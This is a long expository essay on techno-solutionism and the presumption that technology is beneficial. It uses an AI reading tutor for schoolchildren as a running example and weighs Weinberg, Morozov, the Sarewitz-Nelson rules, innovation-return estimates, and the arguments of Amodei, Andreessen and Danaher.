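# Techno-solutionism and the presumption that technology is beneficial in AI development

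## What techno-solutionism and the presumption of benefit mean

Techno-solutionism is the view that technology offers the best way to solve social problems such as poverty, crime or poor schooling. Critics say its adherents tend to redefine problems to suit the technology at hand. It often accompanies the presumption of benefit, the habit of assuming that a new technology improves society unless someone shows otherwise. Both ideas are older than modern AI. In the 1960s engineers and their critics were already arguing about technical remedies for water shortages, unwanted births and race riots, and much of the vocabulary that people now apply to chatbots and AI tutors comes from that argument.

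### Five claims inside one proposal

Imagine a school district that wants to buy an AI reading tutor for its seven-year-olds. The software listens to a child read aloud, corrects mistakes and picks the next story. The district's proposal promises better readers, and that promise contains five separate claims:

1. The tutor works as described. It notices what a seven-year-old has misread and corrects it accurately.
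2. Pupils use it, in ordinary classrooms and after the novelty has gone.
3. The intended outcome improves: by the end of the year the children read better than they would have with no tutor.
4. It does better than the alternatives, such as a human tutor for the weakest readers, or the same money spent on training teachers.
5. It is worth its costs for the people it affects, including the teachers who must plan lessons around it and the children whose voices it records.

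The software might catch every mistake and still go unused. Children might use it daily but mostly learn how to make it move on to the next page. Even if their reading improves, a part-time human tutor might have helped them more. An item on the list doesn't always depend on the ones before it, though. If the district can't find human tutors at any wage, less effective software could still be worth its costs.

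Some of these claims are much harder to test than others. A vendor can show in an afternoon that the software recognises misread words. Showing that children read better takes a school year and a similar group of children without the tutor. Showing that the money could not have done more elsewhere takes another group who got something else. So there is usually evidence that the system works, but not for the other claims. Under the presumption of benefit, people treat evidence that a system works as evidence that anyone uses it, gains from it, gains more than they would from something else, and finds the gain worth the cost. They can do this without ever stating the presumption, as when a school board watches an impressive demonstration and then turns to delivery dates.

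In *The Techno-Pro Attitude*, the philosopher of computing Robin Hill tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind this habit as a formal argument: there is a lack; any lack is a problem; any problem should have a fix; our technologies have some quality X; people should adopt technologies with quality X. Hill tried "smarter" and "more efficient" as X, but neither seemed enough to support the conclusion. Hill then turned to the philosopher Donald Davidson, for whom a reason to act consists of a belief plus a "pro-attitude", roughly something the agent wants or approves of. On that reading, the approval comes first, and technology leaders are making an unspoken judgement that computing is good, which differs from the factual claim that it brings certain benefits. Hill worked from two press reports about unnamed executives, so the paper analyses a way of talking and doesn't show how common the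 attitude is. The distinction between approval and factual claim is still useful, because evidence cannot count against a general approval until somebody turns it into a claim about particular people and particular results.

### Weinberg's fix and Morozov's solutionism

The older of the two main terms, "technological fix," began as praise. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, coined it in 1965, as Johnston recounts in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018), a history drawn largely from Weinberg's letters.

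Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, argued that social problems are hard because they arise from many individuals behaving in ways that society finds unacceptable. Solving one means persuading many people to behave differently, often by giving up something now for a later gain. An engineering problem needs far fewer decisions. Weinberg thought that mobilising the Manhattan Project was simple by comparison once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. He therefore asked whether engineers could get round social problems by turning them into technical ones. Such a fix either removes the problem without changing anyone's attitudes or alters it enough to make it easier to resolve. His best example was the intrauterine device, which requires a single decision from a woman rather than the daily one required by the pill. Similarly, safer cars protect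 drunk drivers even if they keep driving drunk. He also credited the hydrogen bomb with discouraging large wars without changing human nature.

Weinberg was more careful than his later reputation suggests. He called technological solutions "incomplete and metastable", apt to replace one social problem with another, and he conceded that technology "will never replace social engineering". He thought it could widen the options and buy time. He also had an institutional interest, since he ran a large federal laboratory. He ended by pleading with the government to set its laboratories to work on social problems, partly because technical staff and equipment were what it had most readily available. That part of his argument started from the available tools and looked for problems to apply them to.

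Weinberg doubted that Americans would have worried nearly as much about an eventual energy shortage if nuclear energy had not offered a neat solution. He meant this as a point in technology's favour, because he thought a clear remedy helps people focus on a problem. Nearly fifty years later, the writer Evgeny Morozov made much the same observation as a criticism.

Morozov borrowed the word "solutionism" from architecture and urban planning, and called it "unabashedly pejorative". In his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*, excerpted in Policy Options, he used it for the ideology behind recasting complex social situations as neatly defined problems with computable solutions. He said his criticism went beyond the familiar complaint that technical fixes fail on messy problems. He argued that solutionists also invent problems, attacking inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity in politics and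 everyday life, where these "vices are often virtues in disguise". They also reshape the real problems, he argued, so that by the time they have finished, "the problem becomes something else entirely".

Morozov's main example was online university courses in which hundreds of thousands of students graded one another's work and never met an instructor. Such courses may pass on facts, but Morozov took education to mean learning to think critically. He cited Adam Falk, the president of Williams College, who reported that personal contact with professors was the best predictor of students' intellectual success there. Morozov feared that cost-conscious administrators would choose whatever produced the most graduates per dollar, and that support for harder reforms would fade. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Technological Fixes*, he made a similar complaint about a proposal that Facebook introduce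 its users to friendly strangers in distant countries. The proposal treated people's limited interest in world affairs as a communication problem, when they might have social, cultural or political reasons for it.

Falk's finding comes from one college, and keen students may seek out their professors. Morozov relied on what promoters of technology wrote, so his book is better evidence of how people promote technology than of what happens when others use it. In *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, a 2013 interview with him, the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll objected that he too readily used "Quantified Self" enthusiasts, who record data about their own bodies and habits, as straw men. She had spent time with them and found them reflective and often playful. He replied that he had chosen to judge the movement by its manifestos and had no wish to meet its members.

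Morozov also described his safe to Schüll. It is a box with a timer, in which he locks his phone and internet cable so that he can write, along with the screwdrivers he might be tempted to open it with. He admitted that the safe does not change the wider conditions that make it necessary. ITIF, a think tank friendly to technology, raised a similar example against him, a radio he admired whose sound gets worse as the household uses more energy. Neither example refutes him, because he had already granted to Schüll that solutionism is "part of our normal problem-solving apparatus". But if a technical remedy can be sensible to own even though it leaves the deeper cause alone, then leaving that cause alone is not enough reason to condemn a remedy.

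### Neutral definitions, and some neighbouring ideas

Sætra and Selinger (2024), in *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, tried to redefine both terms so that they would not just be insults. They used conceptual engineering, which means redesigning a concept to make it more useful. They wanted definitions that fit ordinary speech, are clear and easy to apply, and involve as little prejudgment as possible. In ordinary speech, a fix is quick and restores something, such as a broken shelf, while a solution deals with a more complicated situation and may produce something new.

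They used this to distinguish techno-fixes from solutionism. A techno-fix is a technological remedy for a social problem. It needs little political power or economic incentive to change individuals' behaviour and doesn't require social norms to change. Electric cars are an example if they leave a city's roads and commuting habits as they are. Solutionism is a way of thinking about social problems that is confident in human reason and typically favours action that alters norms significantly. Handing a country's economic policy to computer systems would be a solutionist project. Techno-solutionism is the technology-driven form of solutionism, with roots in "Promethean optimism about the revolutionary potential of science and engineering".

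This meaning is narrower than the usual one. People commonly call a calorie-counting app solutionist even though it doesn't change social norms, and Sætra and Selinger acknowledge that some of Morozov's own examples would count as techno-fixes under their scheme. The wider sense is more useful for decisions about AI. A hospital board needs a word that covers both a chatbot added to an unchanged clinic and a plan to reorganise the clinic around an algorithm, since in both cases someone has decided that technology is the best remedy. The contrast over norms can then be used to separate modest proposals from ambitious ones.

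*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) briefly describes three ideas that are easy to confuse with techno-solutionism. Technological determinism is the belief that technology is the main driver of social change, for example that literacy spread mainly because of the printing press. A determinist may think the change is for the worse. Technochauvinism, a term from the writer Meredith Broussard, is the conviction that technical methods are inherently superior to other methods, or more objective. It overlaps heavily with techno-solutionism, but it concerns which methods are best, not how a situation came to be seen as a problem. Optimism about technology is only the expectation that it will make life better, which the evidence may justify. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went well beyond optimism when he declared that there is no material problem that "cannot be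 solved with more technology".

The presumption of benefit differs from all of these because it is a rule for how to act when evidence is missing. An official who expects little from AI still follows it if the approval form covers only whether the system works.

### Four hard cases

The redesigned streetcar is a textbook example of a technological fix. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) traces the example to Howard Scott, the leader of Technocracy Inc., an American movement that wanted engineers to replace politicians. Passengers used to ride on crowded running boards and fall off. According to Scott, laws, policing and public education had not stopped them, so engineers built cars without platforms. The case fits Sætra and Selinger's definition perfectly, and it also shows why some fixes work so well. Nobody can fall off the outside once the door closes, so evidence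 that the device works is very nearly evidence that the outcome improves. However, Scott was telling a parable and gave no accident figures. Sætra and Selinger also point out that the story leaves out who designed the dangerous streetcars.

Weight-loss drugs are harder to classify. Sætra and Selinger count the growing use of diabetes drugs against obesity as a techno-fix, on the grounds that neither people's eating and exercise habits nor society's food systems need to change significantly. That description is slightly inaccurate, because the drugs work largely by reducing appetite. People who take them do eat differently, but without the effort of resolving to. The drugs still meet the formal definition, which excludes only remedies that rely heavily on political power or money or that require new norms. But if years of wide use led people to see obesity as a medical condition rather than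 a sign of weak will, the drugs would have changed norms a great deal without requiring that change in order to work. The label "techno-fix" therefore doesn't indicate how much a remedy will end up changing.

The notorious case is Weinberg's proposal to air-condition slum dwellings. In August 1965, police treatment of a Black motorist set off a week of rioting in Watts, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles. Johnston found in the letters that, two days after the rioting ended, Weinberg wrote to President Johnson's science adviser to ask whether some cheap engineering fix might make riots less likely. He had noticed that they seemed to come in the hottest part of the year, so he suggested air conditioning. Four days later he sent the idea to the head of California's riot inquiry, at a price of $40 million for some 150,000 dwellings, or about $267 each. In his 1966 essay he listed it among "really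 fanciful" fixes, but the letters show that he had first proposed it to officials seriously.

Air conditioners would certainly have cooled rooms and families would have used them, but the claim that they would prevent riots rested on the timing of the riots and on a correlation between hot weather and rioting in India that someone had shown Weinberg. He did not compare the scheme with spending the $40 million on jobs or police reform. He did present it as a way to buy time for "more profound social changes", and he called it "possibly heartless". Cooler homes would also have benefited the people living in them, even if they didn't prevent riots. Under the neutral definition, though, air conditioners for Watts and doors for streetcars are the same kind of thing because both leave norms alone, and in Watts those norms included the ones people were rioting about.

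An AI tutor can be a technological fix or an example of solutionism, depending on how a district plans to use it. Weinberg suggested in 1966 that really cheap computers could improve elementary teaching "without having first to improve our elementary teachers", and a reading tutor that supplements ordinary lessons is the same fix with better software. If a district used the identical software to replace teachers, or to let children learn alone at home, it would change what people expect a school to be, and Sætra and Selinger would call that solutionist. Pérez-Urbina uses AI tutors to illustrate a different worry, the belief that they could be the primary answer to educational inequality. That belief would be just as doubtful in a district that changed nothing else about its schools.

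### When a technical fix is likely to work

Weinberg gave no test for telling promising fixes from poor ones. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, finds such a test in three rules that Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, and Richard Nelson, an economist, published in *Nature* in 2008. Arizona State University's announcement of the article, *Experts detail the 3 rules for technological fixes* (2008), presents the rules by comparing vaccinating children with teaching them to read.

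First, the technology must largely embody "the cause-effect relationship connecting problem to solution". A vaccine deals with almost all the important variables in preventing a disease, so it works even in a badly run health system. Second, people must be able to assess the effects by criteria that hardly anyone disputes. When the benefit is that plain, parents, insurers, schools and manufacturers can coordinate without agreeing about much else. Third, research contributes most when it improves an existing standardised technical core. Vaccines have had such a core for more than two centuries, and it came from folk practice before there was any theory. The teaching of reading has no comparable core. No method has dominated for long, and Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective over a century.

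If a problem does not meet the rules, they wrote, nobody should expect a research programme to solve it in the short or medium term, or advertise the programme as likely to do so. The programme's backers should describe it as exploration with "a significant chance of failure". The rules are only for predicting technical progress, so a technology could satisfy all of them and still be unfair or cost too much.

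The AI reading tutor does poorly on the cause-and-effect rule. It supplies practice and correction, but whether a child learns to read also depends on vocabulary, attendance, home life and what the teacher does with the rest of the day. The tutor's result on agreed criteria is mixed, because most people would accept a count of correctly read words as a measure of something, but far fewer would accept it as a measure of reading. AI might change the 2008 verdict on the standardised core, since every classroom can now run the same software and a developer can improve it for all of them at once. But the teaching around the program still varies from room to room, and a new version can recognise speech better without producing better readers. By these rules, the district's use of the tutor is a reasonable experiment, and the district should describe it that way.

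The tutor would score better if the problem were redefined as "children misread words and nobody corrects them", because the software itself would then provide almost the whole remedy, as a vaccine does. Narrowing the problem this way may be honest, since uncorrected errors may matter, but it is also what Morozov complained of. Any technology can pass the rules if the problem is defined narrowly enough, so anyone who uses them has to keep checking against the outcome people originally wanted.

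The economists Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that meeting the rules is neither necessary for progress nor a guarantee of it. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery without a body of theory to draw on or a standardised core to improve. The economists recommend using the rules to help screen technologies. Experts score a technology between 0 and 1 on each rule, and a formula combines the scores into a single measure of promise. Their conditions on the formula include that a higher score on any rule never lowers the result and that a zero on any rule makes the result zero.

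Taking the lowest of the three scores or multiplying them together meets the conditions, but averaging them does not. Suppose that experts gave the tutor 0.3 for cause and effect, 0.5 for agreed criteria and 0.8 for its technical core. The average is 0.53, but the lowest score is 0.3 and the product is 0.12. A strong program should not hide a weak link to the outcome, so here the formal version improves on a loose impression. The battery is a harder case, because Volta's work would have scored close to zero in advance. If no single rule is necessary for progress, it is odd to reject a technology for scoring zero on one of them. A low score seems a good reason to spend cautiously and keep several approaches going, but a weaker reason to stop.

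Sarewitz later warned against drawing large lessons from the success of vaccines. In *The Vaccine Exception*, published in Issues in Science and Technology after the first COVID-19 vaccinations, he called vaccines "an exception, not an exemplar". He contrasted them with face masks, whose benefit depends on their material, how and where people wear them, and how close people stand to others. A century of study had not much reduced the uncertainty about that benefit. He also gave education as an example of a goal that everyone endorses but nobody knows how to achieve reliably. If he is right, the success of vaccines gives very little reason to presume that a new classroom technology will help.

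### An error, or only an outlook?

Critics have a decent case for keeping "techno-solutionism" as the name of a mistake. People do pick the tool first and describe the problem afterwards. Morozov, borrowing a phrase from the urban designer Michael Dobbins, describes this as reaching "for the answer before the questions have been fully asked". If the definition omits this pattern, the pattern has no short name. A loaded word also has a political use, because it at least puts communities on their guard when they are offered a technological fix. Johnston observes that such communities may fail to notice how designers, companies or governments have framed the problem for them.

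Sætra and Selinger answer that defining techno-solutionism as something that fails means treating past disappointments as proof about every future case, when they are only evidence of how likely failure is. They argue that such a definition also hides disagreements about values, because two people may foresee the same consequences and judge them differently, and that it understates how hard it is to change behaviour by other means. They also object to Morozov's suspicions about motive, since outsiders can rarely know whether an entrepreneur is sincere, and selfish people sometimes do useful things.

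Their own definitions are not perfectly neutral. "Promethean" is a loaded word, and their comparison of the two concepts says that techno-fixes may erode a society's resilience "by ignoring root causes". They still have the better argument, mainly because a loaded definition assumes what the evidence should establish. If the word includes the error, nobody can properly apply it to the reading tutor before showing that the district misdescribed its problem or overrated its software, and after that the word adds nothing. In practice people apply it first. It then works as a presumption of harm, with the same defect as the presumption of benefit, because people reach a verdict before looking at the children's reading.

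Pérez-Urbina's results also support treating solutionism as an outlook, perhaps despite the study's framework, which makes it one component of a doctrine of "excessive, often uncritical trust" in technology. The study codes 14 texts that influential AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. The executives held a broad range of positions, and Pérez-Urbina needed a category of "benign" techno-optimism for the more self-critical ones. A benign form is hard to reconcile with a doctrine defined by excess, but an outlook can come in degrees and can suit some problems better than others.

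Morozov's charge that solutionists reshape problems still stands, because anyone can check it case by case by comparing the problem parents and teachers described before a vendor got involved with the problem the finished system addresses. If a school district began with children who could not understand what they read and ended with a count of correctly pronounced words, the charge is true of that project, whether or not the people who ran it are called solutionists.

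## The argument for presuming that technology is beneficial

A school board that approves a reading tutor because new technology usually helps is relying on an argument, even if nobody at the meeting states it. Scientists, economists and technology executives have defended parts of that argument since at least 1945. Put together, the parts run as follows:

1. Past technology has, on average, greatly improved people's health and raised their incomes.
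2. AI is a technology of this kind, or a more powerful one.
3. Inventors keep only a small share of the value they create, so companies build too little.
4. Nobody can foresee most of the good uses of an invention, so demanding proof of benefit in advance stops good projects.
5. Delay costs lives.

The conclusion is that people should build by default, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should have to show why. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen comes closest to asserting all five premises in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), but he writes as a believer and gives few sources. The evidence for them therefore has to come mostly from other people, some of whom would reject the conclusion.

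If the first two premises are true, a good result is likely. The third explains why ordinary commerce does not already produce enough such results. The last two imply that checking has serious drawbacks. Without them, somebody could agree that technology is usually good and still want to examine each project.

### The record of past technology

The first premise has the best evidence. American income per head has risen about 25-fold since 1820 (Jones and Summers, *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, 2020). Life expectancy in the United States rose from 47 years in 1900 to more than 78 in 2018. About 100 of every 1,000 babies born there in 1915 died in infancy, compared with fewer than six in 2017.

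Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research, used similar evidence to ask the president for public money. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress" and proposed a new federal agency to support it. He noted that disease had killed 14.1 of every thousand American soldiers in the First World War and only 0.6 per thousand in the Second. Among the causes he listed penicillin, better vaccines and the insecticide DDT. An estimate of technology's average benefit has to count harms as well as lives saved, and DDT caused both. The US government banned most uses of it in 1972, largely because of the damage to wildlife, though health workers in some countries still spray it inside houses against malaria.

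Andreessen's list of successes runs from the Green Revolution in farming through electric lighting and indoor heating to vaccines. It includes only things people decided to keep, and any list made that way will make technology look good.

The argument also depends on what counts as technology. Clean water and anti-smoking campaigns account for some of the most important gains in life expectancy. Jones and Summers credit these to innovation too, since clean water rested on the germ theory of disease and the campaigns on research into tobacco. That is fair if the premise is about knowledge. But city governments had to lay the pipes, and the tobacco research was needed partly because a rolling machine patented in 1881 had made cigarettes cheap. The record is good evidence for what inventions do in combination with competent public institutions, but weaker evidence for what they do alone.

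The average also doesn't show who gained or when. In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson found long periods in the past thousand years when workers gained little from technical change. They argue that in the early British textile industry, output soared while workers' incomes barely rose for most of a century and their working day grew longer. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from its seeds, turned the American South into a major exporter, but it also made slavery more profitable and led planters to expand it.

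Andreessen holds that technology "drives wages up, not down", and cites 300 years of history. He reasons that employers pay workers according to their marginal productivity, the output that one more worker adds. Acemoglu and Johnson's objection is consistent with this theory. They point out that a machine can raise output per worker while lowering what an extra worker adds. They illustrate this with an old joke in which the factory of the future employs a man to feed the dog and a dog to keep the man away from the machines. Output per employee is very high, but a second man would add nothing, so no owner would raise wages to attract one. They argue that wages rise when technology creates new tasks for people and when workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share.

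This qualifies the first premise but does not overturn it. Economic historians still dispute how flat early industrial wages were, and mill workers' descendants are far richer than the workers themselves were. But the gain took generations to arrive, and it required unions and factory laws as well as machinery. The prediction that AI will raise incomes "on average" may likewise prove right by 2100 even if AI doesn't raise the income of anyone working today.

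### AI as a stronger technology of the same kind

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the most careful version of the second premise in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines AI models that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run in millions of copies at once. He guesses that they could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years.

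He bases that figure on the few discoveries, perhaps one a year, that arguably drive more than half of the progress in biology. They are mostly tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or money. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. So a lack of ingenuity seems to limit the rate of discovery, and much more ingenuity might raise it tenfold. Amodei doubts it could rise a hundredfold, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

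Part of this has already happened in mathematics, the field where waiting matters least. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave an AI model 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which might take a world expert about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than three dollars. Other parts of the second premise may be doubtful, but AI is now a very powerful means of producing knowledge.

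Whether that knowledge will improve health and incomes as earlier technology did is a separate question. A computer can check a proof, but a drug has to be tested in patients for years. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a late-stage trial a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% also said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Amodei expected delays of this kind. He also noted that medicine has an unusually good record of getting its inventions used, which is a reason not to assume that inventions for classrooms will be adopted as readily.

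The words "or a more powerful one" create a separate problem, because the first premise generalises from steam engines, vaccines and telephones. If AI is much like them, their record is a fair guide to its effects. If AI is far more powerful, it could do more good than any of them and also more harm, and their record becomes a worse guide to both. Amodei accepts this, and thinks most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad its risks could be.

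### Why companies might build too little

When a company invents something, other people get most of the benefit. Competitors copy it, customers pay less than it is worth to them, and later inventors build on it. A company that considers only its own profit will therefore pass up projects that would be worth doing for society as a whole.

The usual figure for the inventor's share comes from the economist William Nordhaus. When innovators find a cheaper way to make something, they keep the part of the savings that they don't pass on in lower prices. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) derived equations for these profits, estimated them for American business outside farming, and concluded that innovators captured only a minuscule fraction of the social returns. A 2004 version of the paper put their share at about 2.2% for 1948 to 2001. They kept about 7% of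 the gain at first, and competition reduced that share by about 20% a year.

Andreessen rounds this to 2% and concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". This slightly overstates the case, because the 2% is profit on top of the ordinary return companies earn on the money they invest. A small share also does not by itself show that companies build too little, since other incentives lead them to invest too much. A firm that finds a slightly cheaper way to make a machine may take the whole market from its rivals and grow rich while society gains almost nothing, and several firms may pay separately for the same discovery.

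Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers, the second a former US Treasury secretary, tried to settle the balance by looking at the whole economy at once. They ask what would happen if the United States stopped all innovation for one year and then resumed with exactly the same projects. The country would save a year's research spending. Every later advance would come a year late, so in every future year people would be poorer by one year's growth. The ratio of benefits to costs is then

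(g / r) ÷ (x / y)

where g is the yearly growth in income per head, r is the discount rate (the rate at which future gains count for less than present ones), and x / y is research spending as a share of national income. Jones and Summers take growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and research spending of 2.7%. A permanent gain of 1.8% is worth 0.018 / 0.05, or 36% of one year's income. Dividing by 2.7% gives 13.3, so each dollar of research yields $13.30.

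The attraction of this method is that failed projects are in the costs, and profits that one firm merely takes from another cancel out in the total. Its weak point is the assumption that all growth comes from research spending. The two economists therefore recalculate it under less favourable assumptions, and under some more favourable ones:

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Research produces all growth, at once | $13.30 |
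| Benefits arrive after 10 years | $8.10 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| The new equipment and buildings that growth requires also count as costs | $4.00 |
| Official statistics overstate inflation by 1.1 points a year | $21.50 |
| One additional dollar, instead of the average dollar | $3.70 to $11.40 |

They settle on about $5 as a conservative average. Combining corrections can lower it. For example, if half of all growth came at no cost from workers learning on the job, the $4 in the fourth row would become $2. Getting below $1 is hard without assuming that research contributes very little to growth.

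Innovation can harm outsiders as well as benefit them, and these figures mostly leave out the harms. Leaded petrol gave drivers smoother engines and its makers a profit, while children who lived near busy roads breathed in lead. National income does not count the children's loss as a cost, and the main calculation of Jones and Summers does not deduct pollution or similar damage. But in the fourth row, a year's innovation and the equipment to use it cost 9% of national income and return 36%, so unrecorded harms from each year's innovation would have to reach 27% of national income to cancel the gain. Few estimates of the harm from pollution come near that. A single catastrophic technology could do that much damage, but the figures are based on the American growth record, which contains no such catastrophe.

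The third premise is therefore sound as a claim about research in general, and it supports paying for more research, as Bush wanted. But a government could double its research budget for that reason and still require every resulting product to pass a test.

### Uses nobody foresaw

Jones and Summers give two examples of research with unforeseen benefits. Einstein's theory of general relativity made satellite navigation possible, and ride-hailing companies now depend on it. Research in Yellowstone National Park on bacteria that live in extreme conditions led to the method of copying genes on which the biotechnology industry relies. A reviewer who demanded to know the benefit in advance would have rejected both projects.

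Even when an invention is close to market, people struggle to predict whether it will succeed. Jones and Summers cite a study of a prominent venture capital firm whose partners scored each start-up before investing. The scores barely predicted which ones would make money. If professionals with their own money at stake cannot pick the winners, a review committee is unlikely to. This is the best reason for what its supporters call permissionless innovation. Andreessen draws the strongest conclusion from it, writing that the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe, "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire."

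Harms can be as hard to foresee as benefits. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed very safe when chemists introduced them as refrigerants around 1930, because they did not burn and they replaced gases that poisoned people when a refrigerator leaked. Almost any review at the time would have approved them. More than forty years later, two chemists worked out that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer. If unknown benefits count in favour of a project, unknown harms have to count against it, and we can't tell which are larger just because both are unknown.

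An optimist can reasonably reply that people keep the good uses they discover and drop the bad ones, so over time surprises should do more good than harm. That is roughly what happened with CFCs, which governments agreed to phase out from 1987. But this reply assumes that people can notice the harm and stop it in time. CFCs already in the air stay there for decades. A school can drop a reading program in one meeting, but someone must first notice that the children aren't learning to read.

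The premise also fits some activities much better than others. It is strongest for basic research, which aims to discover something unknown, and it gets weaker as a product gets closer to its users. The seller of a reading tutor, for example, promises a school district better readers, so the district can check for that benefit rather than wait to see what the tutor turns out to be good for.

### What delay costs

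"We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," Andreessen writes, and he calls preventing an AI that could have saved people "a form of murder". That accusation is extravagant, but delay does cause deaths. Amodei gives a more measured example. Regulators took nine months to approve the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, which was very fast by their standards, but he thinks two months or so would arguably have been enough, and people died in the other seven. By Jones and Summers's calculation, delay also reduces income, since a one-year pause in innovation saves 2.7% of a year's national income but loses 36%.

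Both examples concern technology known to be beneficial, either individually, as with the vaccines, or on average, as with the discoveries that the pause delays across a whole economy. But nobody knows in advance whether delaying a single untested product will save lives or lose them. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker sent better evidence of safety. West German pharmacies had been selling it since 1957. By the time the company withdrew it there in 1961, it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Kelsey's delay must have looked to the maker like bureaucratic obstruction at the time, but it spared most American families.

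Amodei's explanation of why drug trials take so long is also an argument against hurrying in general. He blames bureaucracy for some of the delay, but he thinks much of it comes from evaluating drugs that barely work, because small effects take large studies to detect. Regulators approve very effective treatments faster. So, at least if regulators behave sensibly, the longest delays usually affect the drugs that would help patients least.

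Amodei has not concluded that AI companies should build as fast as they can. In his 2024 essay he wrote that he talked more about risks because market forces would deliver many of AI's benefits anyway, while people's choices could greatly change the risks. He later wrote a companion essay about the dangers, which the blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier work. By November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he was proposing that AI companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he still opposed a general pause. Amodei runs a company that profits from AI, and Andreessen invests in such companies, so neither is disinterested. But Amodei made the boldest forecast of AI's benefits and still thinks some delay is worthwhile, so the forecast alone cannot show that all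 delay is wrong.

### From technology on average to one project

Even if all five premises are true in general, the school board still has to decide about one reading tutor, and it needs some reason to think that the average applies to that tutor.

Jones and Summers offer a reason to presume that a new technology is beneficial, though they intended it for research budgets. If nobody can tell good projects from bad ones in advance, the next project is in effect a random draw from the same pool as the others, so its expected return is close to the average. This is a respectable argument, and insurers reason the same way about drivers they know nothing about.

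The average return can be high, however, even when most projects produce nothing. Suppose 100 projects cost $1 million each, and five of them produce benefits worth $100 million each while the other 95 produce none. Together they return $500 million on $100 million, which is the conservative estimate of $5 per dollar. A government that can fund all 100 should do so. But anyone who picks a single project and predicts that it will benefit society will be wrong 95 times out of 100. So even when a group of projects is worth funding, the claim that a given project will help can be false for nearly all of them.

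The people who bear the failures also differ. Backers of a failed research project lose money that they had spread over many investments. But if a school uses a tutor that doesn't work, its seven-year-olds lose a year of reading practice, and a successful product elsewhere doesn't make up for their loss. Andreessen relies on the market to weed out bad products, since a seller must learn or leave "when the buyer fails to show". In a school, however, the district buys the product, and the child who has to use it can't refuse.

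An insurer also stops using the general average once it knows the driver's age and accident record. A school board knows that its tutor is classroom software, and it can ask how earlier classroom software has done. It also knows the size of its classes and how many teachers already feel overloaded. Each of these facts puts the tutor in a smaller group with its own record, which may be much better or worse than that of technology as a whole. The vaccine and the steam engine are then almost irrelevant. The general average is useful mainly to somebody who knows nothing else, and a board in that position could usually learn more from a week of calls to other districts.

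### Danaher's modest optimism

In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher looks for a form of optimism about technology that can survive criticism. He defines techno-optimism as the view that good outweighs bad in the world, or will come to, and that technology is an important part of the reason. In its strongest form, good is certain to prevail by a wide margin, and technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. In its weakest form, it is only possible that good will prevail by a little, with technology playing an important part.

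He argues that anyone defending such a view needs four premises. The first describes the facts, present or future. The second gives the values by which to judge them, such as health, wealth or equality. The third is that the good outweighs the bad by those values, and the fourth is that technology plays a key role in making this so. Many optimists focus on the first and fourth. People who argue about whether social media has been good for people may actually disagree about the second, the choice of values.

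Danaher examines five criticisms:

- People disagree about values. The optimist can reply by showing improvement on many of them at once, as the psychologist Steven Pinker does with life expectancy, poverty, education and much else.
- People get used to improvements and want more. Danaher thinks this applies to feelings of satisfaction but not to things like longer life, since someone who lives to 150 is better off than someone who dies at 70.
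- Growth uses up the planet. Optimists answer that production is becoming more efficient. An aluminium drinks can weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams in 2011. Critics reply that the total is what matters, and that if people use seven times as many cans, they use more aluminium than before.
- Technology alone is not enough. Danaher agrees, and says that material inventions and good institutions are both necessary.
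- Optimism about the future is irrational, because nobody can predict technology more than a few years ahead. He calls this criticism "unassailable" in a sense, though he adds that it counts equally against pessimism.

He gives up the strong forms and defends a modest one. He argues that technology may help the good prevail, and that whether it does depends partly on what people do together. Believing that they can succeed makes people more likely to act in ways that bring about success, so they should cultivate the belief and act on it. He contrasts this with sitting back and trusting that things will turn out well. Jeff Bezos came close to that kind of trust when he told a journalist who asked about climate change that "you can invent your way out of any box", although he also called for determination and strong goals.

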